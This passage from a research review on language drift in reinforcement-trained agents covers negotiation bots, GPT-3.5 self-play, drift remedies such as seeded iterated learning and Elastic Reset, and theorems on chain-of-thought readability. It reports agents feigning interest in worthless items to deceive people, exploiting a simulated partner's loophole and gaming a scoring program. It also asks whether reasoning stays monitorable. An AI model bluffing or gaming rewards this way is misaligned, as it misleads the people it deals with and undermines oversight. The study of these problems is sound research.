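It is less clear whether the exchange was a working code. Kahn calls it an efficient shorthand and interprets a similar message, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". If repetition stood for a number, Alice's messages would be hard to explain. Three of them repeat "to me" eight times, but a game has at most seven objects under the published rules. All three are also 20 words long and break off after a final "to", which looks more like a loop running into a length limit than a count. The loss of grammar is obvious, so this is structural drift. Showing that the words had also acquired new meanings would require comparing many such messages with the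 items at stake and the deals that followed.

Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* found too little information to tell whether the bots' English resembled a new human language, and guessed that it was a by-product of an experimental accident.

Kahn returned to the story because of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents had appeared to ask for private channels in early 2026. He points out that these agents' weights were fixed, so they were not learning a language from one another. The requests more likely came from science fiction and human forum posts in their training data, and some of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to people marketing messaging apps.

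### Feigned interest in worthless items

A less publicised result of the 2017 experiment matters more for people who read what agents write. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if it were a concession.

In one example, the pool has four books, two hats and a ball. The hats are worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else is worth nothing to it. The agent opens by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refuses, saying the ball is no use to them. The agent then asks for only the hats. This looks like a large concession because the agent is giving up four books, even though they are worth nothing to it. The person accepts, and the agent gets all 10 of its points while the person gets 6.

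Feigning interest only works if the words keep their ordinary meaning. The person has to understand "everything else" as including the books, believe that the agent wants them, and see getting them as a gain. If "books" had come to mean something else between the agent and its training partner, the offer would have confused the person. The tactic is therefore not semantic drift, and it is hardly pragmatic drift either, since the frozen partner and a person would both wrongly conclude that the agent wanted the books.

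It is harder to decide whether feigned interest counts as functional drift in the wider sense, because the language serves the task but leaves a person with a false belief about what the agent values. Task reward also encourages the agent to depart from its human examples. Lewis and colleagues note that the people in their dialogues were generally honest, so an agent that imitates them seldom writes a deceptive message, even where one would earn more reward.

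On the other hand, drift means a change away from human use, and bluffing is a normal human use of language. Facebook described this tactic in its announcement as one "that people use regularly". The person in the example was not strictly honest either, because the ball was worth something to them. If every bluff counted as language drift, the term would cover most strategic deception, including by people, and would no longer identify an effect of training.

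The example also doesn't show that training produced the bluff, because the agent used planning as well as reinforcement learning, and planning can find a deceptive message without changing the weights. Even "feigned" may be too strong, since an agent that opened every negotiation by asking for nearly everything would have sent the same first message.

Comparing rates answers these objections. Suppose an item is worthless to a negotiator 20% of the time, and people open by asking for an item 70% of the time when they value it and 10% of the time when they don't. When a person asks for the books, there is about a 3% chance that the books are worthless to them. If training makes an agent ask for worthless items 60% of the time instead of 10%, that chance rises to about 18%, and anyone who reads the agent's request as they would a person's is misled far more often. The request has become weaker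 evidence of what the agent wants, even though its words still mean the same thing.

By this test, feigned interest counts as functional drift when training makes it more common than it is among people in the same situation. An agent that feigns interest as often as people do may be deceptive, but its language hasn't drifted. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often their agents or their human negotiators feigned interest, so their examples show that the behaviour occurs but not that it is drift.

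Agreeing to one deal and entering another is a different failure from feigning interest. A person misled about the agent's values still receives the items they agreed to, but a person misled about what the agent will do may lose everything they bargained for. The game's reward punishes broken deals, because mismatched entries score zero, but it gives full points for a successful bluff. An agent trained in this game therefore has no reason to stop bluffing, and its good record of keeping deals is weak evidence of how it would behave if breaking them earned more reward.

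### Training the choice of message instead of the wording

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) tried to keep negotiators' English intact by changing what the reward adjusts. Normally, the reward adjusts every word. Here, the agent instead first chooses a *latent action*, a hidden code that roughly represents what the message should do, and a second network, the decoder, turns the code into words.

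The best version for negotiation uses ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion codes. The network that chooses the code and the decoder both learn from human dialogues, without anyone labelling what the codes mean. Reinforcement learning then updates only the first network and keeps the decoder frozen. The method also makes it easier to assign credit, because the agent makes one choice per turn instead of one per word.

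Zhao and colleagues compared the latent-action agent with a word-by-word agent that received one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates, the same ratio Lewis and colleagues had used. The latent-action agent received no supervised updates during this stage. The last column shows the number of different messages each agent used across 200 test scenarios.

| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Deals | Different messages |
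|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word by word, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-by-word agent earned slightly more reward, but used only five different messages. Zhao and colleagues found that it exploited a loophole in the simulated partner, which would eventually give in if the agent kept insisting on the same items. In one dialogue, the agent writes "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner agrees the third time, just after insisting that it had to have the hat. The latent-action agent asked about preferences, made different offers and held out for key items.

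This result supports Lewis and colleagues' caution about perplexity. "I need the hat and ball" is good English, and it was true, because both items were worth points to the agent. An agent that has come to use only five sentences will predict most human messages badly, even if it writes those five well, so a rise in perplexity from 5.23 to 8.23 is weak evidence of broken English.

In a second test, perplexity and grammar did worsen together. Zhao and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a system answers requests for information such as train times, and rewarded agents for supplying what was requested. The word-by-word agent, now without supervised updates, raised its success rate from 61% to 79%, but its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4. It had learned to string together placeholders for train numbers and dates, which met the scoring program's criteria. The latent-action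 agent also reached 79%, while its BLEU score fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Giving the word-by-word agent one supervised update per hundred reinforcement updates repaired much of its language but limited its reward.

Freezing the decoder therefore protects grammar well, as the frozen captioner did for the rerankers in the picture game. It does not prevent feigned interest, because a code for "ask for the books" produces the same sentence whether or not the agent wants them. Zhao and colleagues also tested their negotiators only against a simulated partner. The 2017 agents had also done well against a simulated partner, but people later walked away from negotiations with them.

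### Ten rounds of self-play with GPT-3.5

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) repeated the negotiation game with GPT-3.5, a large language model, and finally tested the model with people. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues of players that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds, with no human dialogues and no KL penalty in their main experiments. The method doesn't use a policy gradient, but task reward still determines which text the model learns from.

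They varied the players' reward. In the original, semi-competitive game, each player earns the value of its own items. In the cooperative game, both earn the sum of the two values. The table also gives the share of games that ended in a *Pareto-optimal* deal, in which no other division would give either player more without giving the other less.

| Game and measure | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
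|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive: deals | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Semi-competitive: Pareto-optimal | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| Cooperative: deals | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Cooperative: Pareto-optimal | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

Reinforcement learning made deals with people less common in the 2017 experiments, but self-play made them far more common with GPT-3.5. Its scores with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the semi-competitive game and from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 in the cooperative one. The agents' starting points explain much of the difference between the two results. Lewis and colleagues' agent had already learned the game from people, whereas GPT-3.5 before self-play invented items, forgot its own values and submitted impossible proposals.

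Self-play mostly taught GPT-3.5 to finish the game. In the semi-competitive game, the correlation between rounds of training and the model's score with people was 0.29 over all games but −0.04 among games that ended in a deal, so the model was not getting better deals from people. When it played with itself, the correlation among games that ended in a deal was still 0.34.

### How much of the gap is human error?

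Liao and colleagues attribute part of the lower agreement with people to human mistakes, such as not reading a long message to the end and then submitting the wrong proposal. But even two people playing the same semi-competitive game in the 2017 data reached a deal in only 80.1% of games, 3.6 points more often than people did with the trained GPT-3.5 (76.5%). That comparison suggests that most of the 20-point gap between 96.4% and 76.5% would remain even if the model wrote exactly as people do.

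The comparison probably makes the model look too good, though. Liao and colleagues paid people for every point they earned, while the 2017 players received a bonus only for a perfect score and had more reason to rush. Two people paid per point might have agreed more than 80% of the time.

Mistaken proposals explain less of the gap in the cooperative game. In self-play, 91.0% of games ended in a deal and 89.6% in a Pareto-optimal one, so about 98% of deals were Pareto-optimal. With people, the figures were 64.0% and 38.0%, so only 59% of deals were. If games with people had ended in a deal as often as in self-play, and 59% of those deals had still been Pareto-optimal, 54% of games would have had a Pareto-optimal outcome, 36 points below self-play. A person who misreads a message and enters the wrong numbers usually causes a failed deal rather than a poor one, so something else must account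 for most of the shortfall.

A likely cause is that the copies often tell each other the exact value of every item, as Liao and colleagues observed. Finding the best division is then simple arithmetic. A person may not share their own values in return, or may not do the calculation. The habit works better with some partners than others, but it isn't a private code, because anyone can understand "hats are worth 3 to me". In the semi-competitive game, where both sides have less reason to reveal their values, the model's deals were Pareto-optimal more often with people (64%) than with itself (48%).

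Failures due to message length are harder to attribute to people alone, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, because a message that people don't finish has also failed to communicate. In the cooperative game, dialogues became considerably longer over training. The reward didn't discourage this, since a copy of the model processes every word. In the semi-competitive game, dialogues became shorter, perhaps because long arguments tended to end without a deal and the filter removed them. Vocabulary shrank in the semi-competitive game but held steady or grew in the cooperative one.

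Some signs suggest that longer training would have widened the gap. In the cooperative game, scores with people began to fall before the tenth round. Even a perfect division would average only 15 points per game, so with deals in 64% of games the average score could be at most about 9.6, well below the peak of 11.6. Another model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's semi-competitive games and then trained through self-play. Between its second and third rounds, its score fell from 5.8 to 3.6 with people, but only from 5.8 to 5.6 with itself.

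The samples are small. Liao and colleagues collected 1,175 dialogues with people. If they divided these evenly among about two dozen versions of the model, each figure is based on about 50 dialogues, and a 64% agreement rate would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. They also suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to self-play.

### Honesty after self-play

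Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to flag messages and proposals in the self-play games that misstated the player's values, were impossible given the items, or contradicted what the players had agreed. The flagged share fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. When the researchers checked 100 messages by hand, their judgments matched GPT-4's on 92.

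They contrast this with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported, and conclude that mostly honest and accurate messages are a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict. But the measure combines lies with mistakes, and the untrained model made many mistakes. Deliberate-looking misstatements could therefore have become more common while the total fell, although they can't have exceeded 6% after training. The measure would also miss the tactic in the 2017 example, because an agent that asks for four worthless books doesn't state their value, propose anything impossible or contradict an agreement.

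### When both players enter the wrong share

A third version of the game, which was strictly competitive, came closest to the broken deal that Lu and colleagues had imagined. Each player earned its own points minus the other's. After the discussion, each player was supposed to enter its own share, but the model learned to enter its opponent's, which Liao and colleagues call an inverted proposal.

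Suppose the pool has three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the first will take the books and the second everything else. The entries add up to the whole pool if both players enter their own shares, but also if each enters the other's share. In the second case, the program still accepts the deal and gives each player what the other was supposed to get. This is the swapped code from the two-bird game, applied to proposals instead of words.

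When the model negotiates with a person, the inversion makes the deal fail. The model enters two hats and a ball, the person correctly enters the same, and the program counts four hats, two balls and no books, so both score zero. In preliminary tests, the model failed to reach a deal with people in roughly 95% of games. Liao and colleagues attribute this to how few strictly competitive games ended in a valid deal. With so few examples to learn from, the model could learn inversion from a handful of games that had succeeded that way.

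The person sees the model agree to one division and enter another, but the model gains nothing from this, and the messages before the deal may have been entirely accurate. Anyone who compares the agreed division with the entry will immediately see that the two are inverted. Feigned interest leaves no such mismatch, because the agent enters exactly what it agreed to, and only its private values show that it conceded something worth nothing to it.

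## Which training methods stop which kind of drift

Researchers trying to stop drift have mostly measured grammar and word meaning, because they tested their methods in the translation game, where every message has a human version to compare it with. The evidence is therefore much stronger on broken English than on fluent sentences that mislead, such as those an agent uses to feign interest in books.

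### Seeded iterated learning

Linguists use a model called iterated learning to study how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. A learner who hears only a few examples can pick up regular patterns but tends to lose irregular ones. Lu and colleagues used this effect to filter out what an agent picks up from task reward. In the translation game, their method repeats the following steps:

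1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 updates, during which their English can drift.
3. Have the English-writing teacher translate French captions, choosing the most probable word each time.
4. Train the English-writing student to imitate those translations for 200 updates.
5. Freeze that student and train the German-writing student on its messages for 300 updates.

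The short imitation stage filters out drift. In most rounds, a separate language model gave the student's English a higher probability than the English of the teacher the student had just imitated. After pretraining, the agents see the French and German captions but no human English.

"Seeded" means that each student continues from the previous student's weights instead of starting from random ones. Lu and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that when ideal learners start afresh each generation, they end up with a language that doesn't depend on the original one. The language can stay close to the original if each student stays close to its teacher and the number of examples grows slowly over the generations. Neural networks are not ideal learners, so the theory is only a guide. When every student restarted from the pretrained model, the task score soon stopped improving.

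Lu and colleagues report that training on task reward alone, without a length cap, raised German BLEU by 11.3 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2. The English loss is larger in the table below, which shows each run at its best German score. "Penalty per token" measures fluency (lower is better), and "Picture found" is the image-retrieval score.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Penalty per token | Picture found |
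|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task reward, length cap | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Supervised updates, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised updates, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised updates, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

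Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. This protection lasts only while the procedure runs. When training switched to task reward alone after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score immediately began to drop sharply while the German score kept rising.

It is harder to tell which kind of drift seeded iterated learning stopped. Under task reward alone, fluency and picture retrieval collapsed together, and a retrieval system can't find a picture from gibberish. A method that only prevented gibberish would therefore improve both scores. With seeded iterated learning, fluency became better than before the game, but retrieval stayed flat. The messages kept their content on average, which doesn't show that the method would undo a swapped word. An agent that always writes "punk" for "child" follows a regular pattern,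 which a student could probably learn as easily as the correct word.

A toy version of the signalling game gives better evidence on meaning. Each of its 3,125 objects has five properties, with five possible values per property and one correct word per value. The researchers pretrained the agents on only ten objects, so the sender began with about 65% of its words right. With task reward alone, the receiver went on to identify more properties than the sender named correctly, so it had learned to interpret some of the sender's wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored higher than task reward alone on both the task and word accuracy. It worked best with a moderate number of task updates per round, because with too few, imitation kept interrupting task learning, and with too many, the teacher drifted before the student copied it.

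The agent still struggled with rare words in the translation game. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent had already failed on this caption, with "a man named after a rock man", so there was little good English to preserve. In another caption, the agent wrote that a woman plays "a piece on his violin", although the pretrained agent had written "her". French uses the same word for "his" and "her", and a partner writing in German can work out the right pronoun from "woman", so the agent loses little reward by getting it wrong.

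Twenty-two people compared the translations. When they could see the French, they preferred this method's English to the task-reward agent's in 88% of comparisons and to the pretrained agent's in 60%. They preferred the pretrained agent's English to this method's in 59% of comparisons without the French. Neither the 60% nor the 59% result is statistically significant, and each probably rests on only a few dozen comparisons.

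### Human text during task training

A simpler remedy is to keep training on the pretraining data during the game. The agent then minimises the task loss plus a weighted loss on human translations. According to Sullivan and Koller, human text should help because supervised training pulls the model towards a fixed body of text, which limits how far it can drift while still fitting that text well.

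In the table, a weight of 0.1 did not stop the English from drifting. A weight of 5 gave the best English, but the German score was 3.65 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. At a weight of 1, the agent kept its English and lost less than one point in German. Its picture retrieval was slightly higher than with seeded iterated learning (23.7% against 21.7%), but its English was less probable. A developer more worried about word meaning might therefore choose a weight of 1, while one more worried about grammar might choose seeded iterated learning.

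The good result at a weight of 1 did not last in longer runs. In their October 2020 follow-up, Lu and colleagues found that English BLEU suddenly and reliably collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the task score. Sullivan and Koller's limit applies to supervised training alone, and the collapse shows that a model trained on a mixture of the two losses can still drift.

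Lu and colleagues suspect that the two losses eventually conflict. The human text consists of talks, while the game uses captions. Early in training, the updates from the two losses are roughly unrelated, but they begin to point in opposite directions when the English collapses. This is a correlation, and the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear.

Seeded iterated learning has a different weakness. Its agents were worse at predicting human translations, even though their English looked fluent. One likely reason is that each student learns only from the teacher's most probable wording, which is less varied than what people write.

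The follow-up therefore combines the methods in what it calls *supervised seeded iterated learning*. The teacher trains on both the task and human text, while the student only imitates the teacher. This avoided the late collapse and gave the highest English BLEU of the methods compared, with a German score similar to the others. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as plain mixing. Adding human translations to the student's training data instead was unstable and needed careful tuning. The follow-up does not include a picture-retrieval test, so it adds little evidence about semantic drift.

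### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, act on the weights directly. While the agent's weights $\theta$ train as usual, the program keeps a running average of them, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after every step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

At long intervals, the method replaces the agent's weights with a running average of those weights, resets the average to the pretrained weights, and continues training. It takes very little computation because it doesn't need the pretraining data or an imitation stage.

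The researchers tested it in the translation game with larger networks, training for 50,000 updates with a reset every 23,000 and running each method five times. They used a different version of BLEU, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| English-writing agent frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Task reward | 33.2 | 29.6 |
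| Language-model KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Supervised updates | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept its English score intact and gave up only 0.3 points on German. After the first reset, the English score jumped back up, and the German score recovered within 5,000 updates. The final scores were measured only 4,000 updates after the second reset, which somewhat favors the method. But it also had the best English score at every German score it reached during training.

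Why it works is less clear. With $\eta=0.99$, the pretrained weights make up only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, of the average after 1,000 updates, so by the time of a reset the average covers little more than the last few hundred updates. If the program follows the formula exactly, the English must recover mainly because averaging smooths out recent noisy changes. This fits the result in the translation game, where leaving out the return to the pretrained weights made almost no difference, although leaving it out did matter in a later test.

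Seeded iterated learning did worse here than task reward alone, in both languages. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked for many months with the method's inventors, two of whom, Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, co-wrote both papers, but they could not reproduce the original results, even with the older type of network. Students did not improve on their teachers. The team suspects a difference in the pretrained models. Until someone finds the cause, the high scores from 2020 are weak grounds for expecting the method to work elsewhere.

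Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried Elastic Reset on two tasks that are not strictly cases of language drift, because the reward scores the text itself. In one, GPT-2, an early language model, completed film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for PPO (a common policy-gradient method) with a KL penalty. Perplexity on real reviews rose from 32.45 to 33.32 with Elastic Reset and to 33.45 with PPO. Both differences between the methods are within the reported uncertainty. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of drift here, because a model trained to be positive should become worse at predicting negative reviews.

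In the other task, LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained to answer technical questions using a reward learned from users' votes. Elastic Reset raised the reward by 0.96 and PPO by 0.81. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the original model solved 11.0% at the first attempt. It solved 7.8% after PPO and 11.0% after Elastic Reset. These scores are good evidence that Elastic Reset protects skills the reward doesn't cover, but we can learn little from programming tests about whether a reader would draw the right conclusion from an answer.

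### Training with several partners

People keep to a common language partly because they have to talk to many others. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) tried to give agents the same incentive in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*. One agent asks ten questions about a picture it cannot see, and another answers them. Both earn reward when the questioner's estimate of the picture improves. In the community versions, one questioner trains with three answerers or three questioners train with one answerer, and a randomly chosen pair trains on each batch of pictures.

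The researchers asked 61 people to rank four systems' dialogues about 102 pictures from best (1) to worst (4).

| Average rank | Human examples only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
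| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |

The community agents ranked about as well as agents that had only imitated people, and their task performance held up. Each of the three partners received only a third of the training, but that can't fully explain why they drifted less. The lone questioner with three answerers trained on as many conversations as the questioner in the single pair, yet its grammar ranked better, at 2.24 instead of 3.67.

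Training agents in a community doesn't remove the swapped code from the two-bird game, though. A sender paired at random with three receivers adapts to their average habits. If all three start as copies of a receiver that usually misreads "heron", the sender still learns the wrong word, and the group can settle on one shared code. Agarwal and colleagues started each group from identical pretrained agents. Their judges read the dialogues but never took a partner's place, so the rankings show better grammar and relevance but don't test for pragmatic drift.

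### Separating the question from its wording

In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) paired their agent with human partners. Their agent sees a small set of pictures and asks questions to find out which one its partner has in mind. It first learned from human examples to ask single questions, then played longer games with no human dialogue to imitate.

Like the latent-action negotiator, the agent chooses a code for what to ask, and the decoder that turns the code into words stays frozen during task training. The code has 128 variables, each with four possible values. During pretraining, a penalty limits unnecessary information in the code.

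A fixed partner alone doesn't prevent structural drift. The partner was a frozen question-answering model throughout, but an ordinary version of the agent, whose wording the reward could change, still drifted into gibberish. In a game with nine photographs and nine questions, the ordinary agent picked the right photograph 78% of the time, compared with 53% for the agent with frozen wording. However, the ordinary agent's questions had a perplexity of 40.66, compared with 2.55 for the other agent's.

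With people answering live, the order was different:

| Agent | Correct guesses with people answering |
|---|---|
| No task training | 22.92% |
| Ordinary task training | 44.90% |
| Separate code, frozen wording | 69.39% |

These percentages exactly match 11 of 48, 22 of 49 and 34 of 49 games, so the samples were probably about that small. If so, the 24-point lead over ordinary training would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence.

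Freezing the part of the model that words the questions seems to have helped less than the method's design suggests. When Cogswell and colleagues trained that part too, the automatic scores hardly changed, though they found the questions somewhat less understandable. Removing the pretraining penalty did more damage, raising perplexity from 2.45 to 4.27 in a version with a continuous code. Much of the task gain came from keeping better track of the answers rather than asking better questions, so the agent could improve a good deal without changing its language.

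This is the closest any of these methods came to a functional test. But the ordinary agent's questions were often unintelligible, so people's trouble with them is mostly evidence of structural drift. Detecting pragmatic drift would have required two agents that both asked clear, relevant questions and differed only in how useful people's answers were.

### Rewards for readable reasoning

Recent work on reasoning models tries to keep the chain of thought readable by rewarding readability directly. One problem is that models switch languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models' reasoning towards the language that dominated their pretraining, most severely for languages with little training text. Countermeasures partly prevented the switch but removed much of the gain in accuracy.

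*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports better control over the language of reasoning. Models trained in one language and rewarded for reasoning in it did so 94.9% of the time, but for prompts in languages they had not trained on, they reasoned in the prompt's language only 35% of the time. Keeping the reasoning readable also still lowered performance. In multilingual training, models did 6.6 percentage points better when rewarded for reasoning in English than when rewarded for using the prompt's language. These rewards check only which language the model writes in, so they don't prevent fluent but misleading explanations.

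*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) addresses a problem closer to functional drift. Reasoning is causally important if the model uses it to reach its answer, and verifiable if an outside reader can get from the reasoning to the same answer. Rewarding correct answers guarantees neither property. Adding both to the reward improved them while preserving accuracy, so making reasoning more readable doesn't always lower the task score. But if the outside reader is another model, training may favor reasoning that works better for that model than for people, as happened in the picture game, where speakers learned phrases that worked better on a fixed machine listener than on people.

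### Functional drift was hardly measured

Nobody measured functional drift in the tests of seeded iterated learning, supervised mixing, their combination or Elastic Reset. In the translation game, the researchers could have asked people to pick the right picture using the agent's English, then compared their success with the trained partner's. But the game can't show whether an agent agrees to one thing and does another, because the agent only translates.

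There is also little reason to expect these methods to stop bluffing that earns reward. If a teacher earns more points by asking for books that are worthless to it, it will learn to do so, and its student will imitate the request, which is a regular English sentence. Mixing in honest human examples might help more, although it did not prevent feigned interest in the 2017 negotiations.

The table includes the remedies from the earlier experiments for comparison.

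| Method | Kind of drift measured | Result | Were people tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model reward | Structural and semantic | Restored grammar but few content words | No |
| Language-model and picture rewards | Structural and semantic | Restored grammar and somewhat more content | No |
| Multitask training | Semantic | About a third fewer mismatches between command and action | No |
| Fixed listener | Pragmatic, through success with people | People's success changed by −3 to +6 points | Yes, as listeners |
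| Noisy-channel reranker | Structural, semantic and pragmatic | People succeeded 86% of the time, against 78% with the plain captioner | Yes, as listeners |
| Seeded iterated learning | Structural and semantic | English preserved in 2020; not reproduced in 2023 | Only to compare sentences |
| Supervised updates | Structural and semantic | English preserved at first, with a late collapse in long runs | Only to compare sentences |
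| Supervised seeded iterated learning | Mainly structural | No late collapse | No |
| Elastic Reset | Overall English BLEU | English preserved for 0.3 points of German | No |
| Several partners | Structural, and relevance | Ranked about as well as imitation of people | Only to rank dialogues |
| Separate code, frozen wording | Structural, and success with people | 69% correct with people, against 45% for ordinary training | Yes, as live partners |
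| Reward for reasoning language | Choice of language | 94.9% in the training language; English reasoning scored higher | Automatic measure |
| Reward for verifiable reasoning | Whether the reasoning supports the answer | Improved without loss of accuracy | Measured with an outside verifier |

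## Drift in language models trained by reinforcement learning today

Most recent evidence on language drift comes from the chain of thought of reasoning models rather than from messages to a partner. The model writes this text and reads it back while working out the answer, so the speaker and the listener are the same network. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), a common way to train such models, a program checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chain of thought affects the reward only through that answer.

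Much of the earlier analysis applies here. A model that reads its own writing is an extreme case of a joint partner, because every update can change both how it uses a phrase and how it responds to that phrase. If it starts to write "the final cost" for a running total and reads the phrase the same way, the answer is still correct and the reward doesn't fall. A person who reads the chain of thought is in the same position as the annotators in the picture game.

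The comparison is limited because the listener in the picture game received only the speaker's sentence, while a language model also carries forward internal calculations from every earlier word. Information can therefore pass from one step to the next without appearing in the text, so a chain of thought can be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer even if its language hasn't drifted.

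### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller published the most formal treatment of the problem in October 2026. In symbols, their definition of drift as an average KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, and $P_{HL}$ and $\pi$ give the probabilities that people and the model would write each combination of chain of thought and answer. The order of the two distributions matters. This divergence averages over texts that people write and grows when the model hardly ever writes them. The KL penalty used in training runs the other way. It averages over texts that the model writes and grows when the reference model would hardly ever write them.

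### The three theorems

The expected reward $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer, averaged over the training questions. Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_n$ in which the expected reward never falls. Their first theorem is that such runs have no upper limit on drift, whatever model they start from:

$$\sup_{\text{RLVR runs}}\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

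The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. As this model's share of a mixture with the starting model grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of everything else people might write shrinks towards zero.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of worked examples and its average error on them never rises. For each starting model and set of examples, there is a finite number $\gamma$ that drift cannot exceed:

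$$\sup_{\text{supervised runs}}\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)\le\gamma<\infty$$

The distance between human language and the examples is fixed, and the model's error rises if it moves far from the examples. But $\gamma$ can be very large, because its formula includes the largest ratio between the probability that people write some text and the probability of that text in the training data. If people write a certain solution with probability $10^{-6}$ and its probability in the training data is $10^{-20}$, the limit is at least about $10^{14}$ nats. Drift under supervised training is therefore finite, but the theorem doesn't show that it is small.

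The third theorem links drift to reward. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of all models whose drift is at most $\epsilon$. Then for every $\epsilon\ge0$ there is a larger limit $\delta>\epsilon$ such that

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\delta)}\mathcal{R}(\pi)>\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)}\mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

Relaxing the limit on drift far enough always allows a higher reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore earns less reward. Mixing a little of the highest-reward model into the best model within a given limit raises the reward. The mixture's drift must exceed that limit, since otherwise the original model would not have been the best within it.

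### Why unlimited drift need not be unreadable

Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to suggest that developers cannot make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because LD can grow without bound while every sentence stays readable.

Suppose people solve an easy problem correctly 99% of the time. A model learns to write exactly what people write when they get it right, and makes a mistake only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 0.08 nats. As its mistakes become rarer, the drift grows towards infinity, although anyone who could follow a correct human solution could follow the model's. The third theorem holds here, since a limit on drift does limit the reward, but a limit of 0.08 nats still allows the model to answer correctly in all but one of a million attempts.

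Keeping to a single style has the same effect. Suppose people write half their solutions in words and half in equations. One model always writes clear solutions but uses words in only one of every four million. Another model started out writing exactly as people do and now writes nonsense 999 times in 1,000. Both have drifted by about 6.9 nats. If the divergence used in the KL penalty were measured against human language, the first model would be only about 0.7 nats away. The second model's distance would depend on how improbable its nonsense was in human language, and could be very large.

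Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift in their theorem could come entirely from the answers, with the chains of thought unchanged, but they argue that this would still be language drift. If a model kept human reasoning but gave the right answer to a problem that most people get wrong, it would often write a mistaken argument followed by a correct conclusion. A reader could no longer take the argument at its ordinary meaning. That would be a serious failure, and if it misled readers about how the model decides, it would be functional drift.

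But if one person in a thousand solves the problem, the model can instead write that person's kind of solution nearly every time. Its drift would be several nats, and its reasoning would be as clear as that person's. On a problem that nobody has solved, the model has to write a new argument, but it can still use existing words. Only experiments can settle whether a readable argument is harder for a model to find or to use than an unreadable one.

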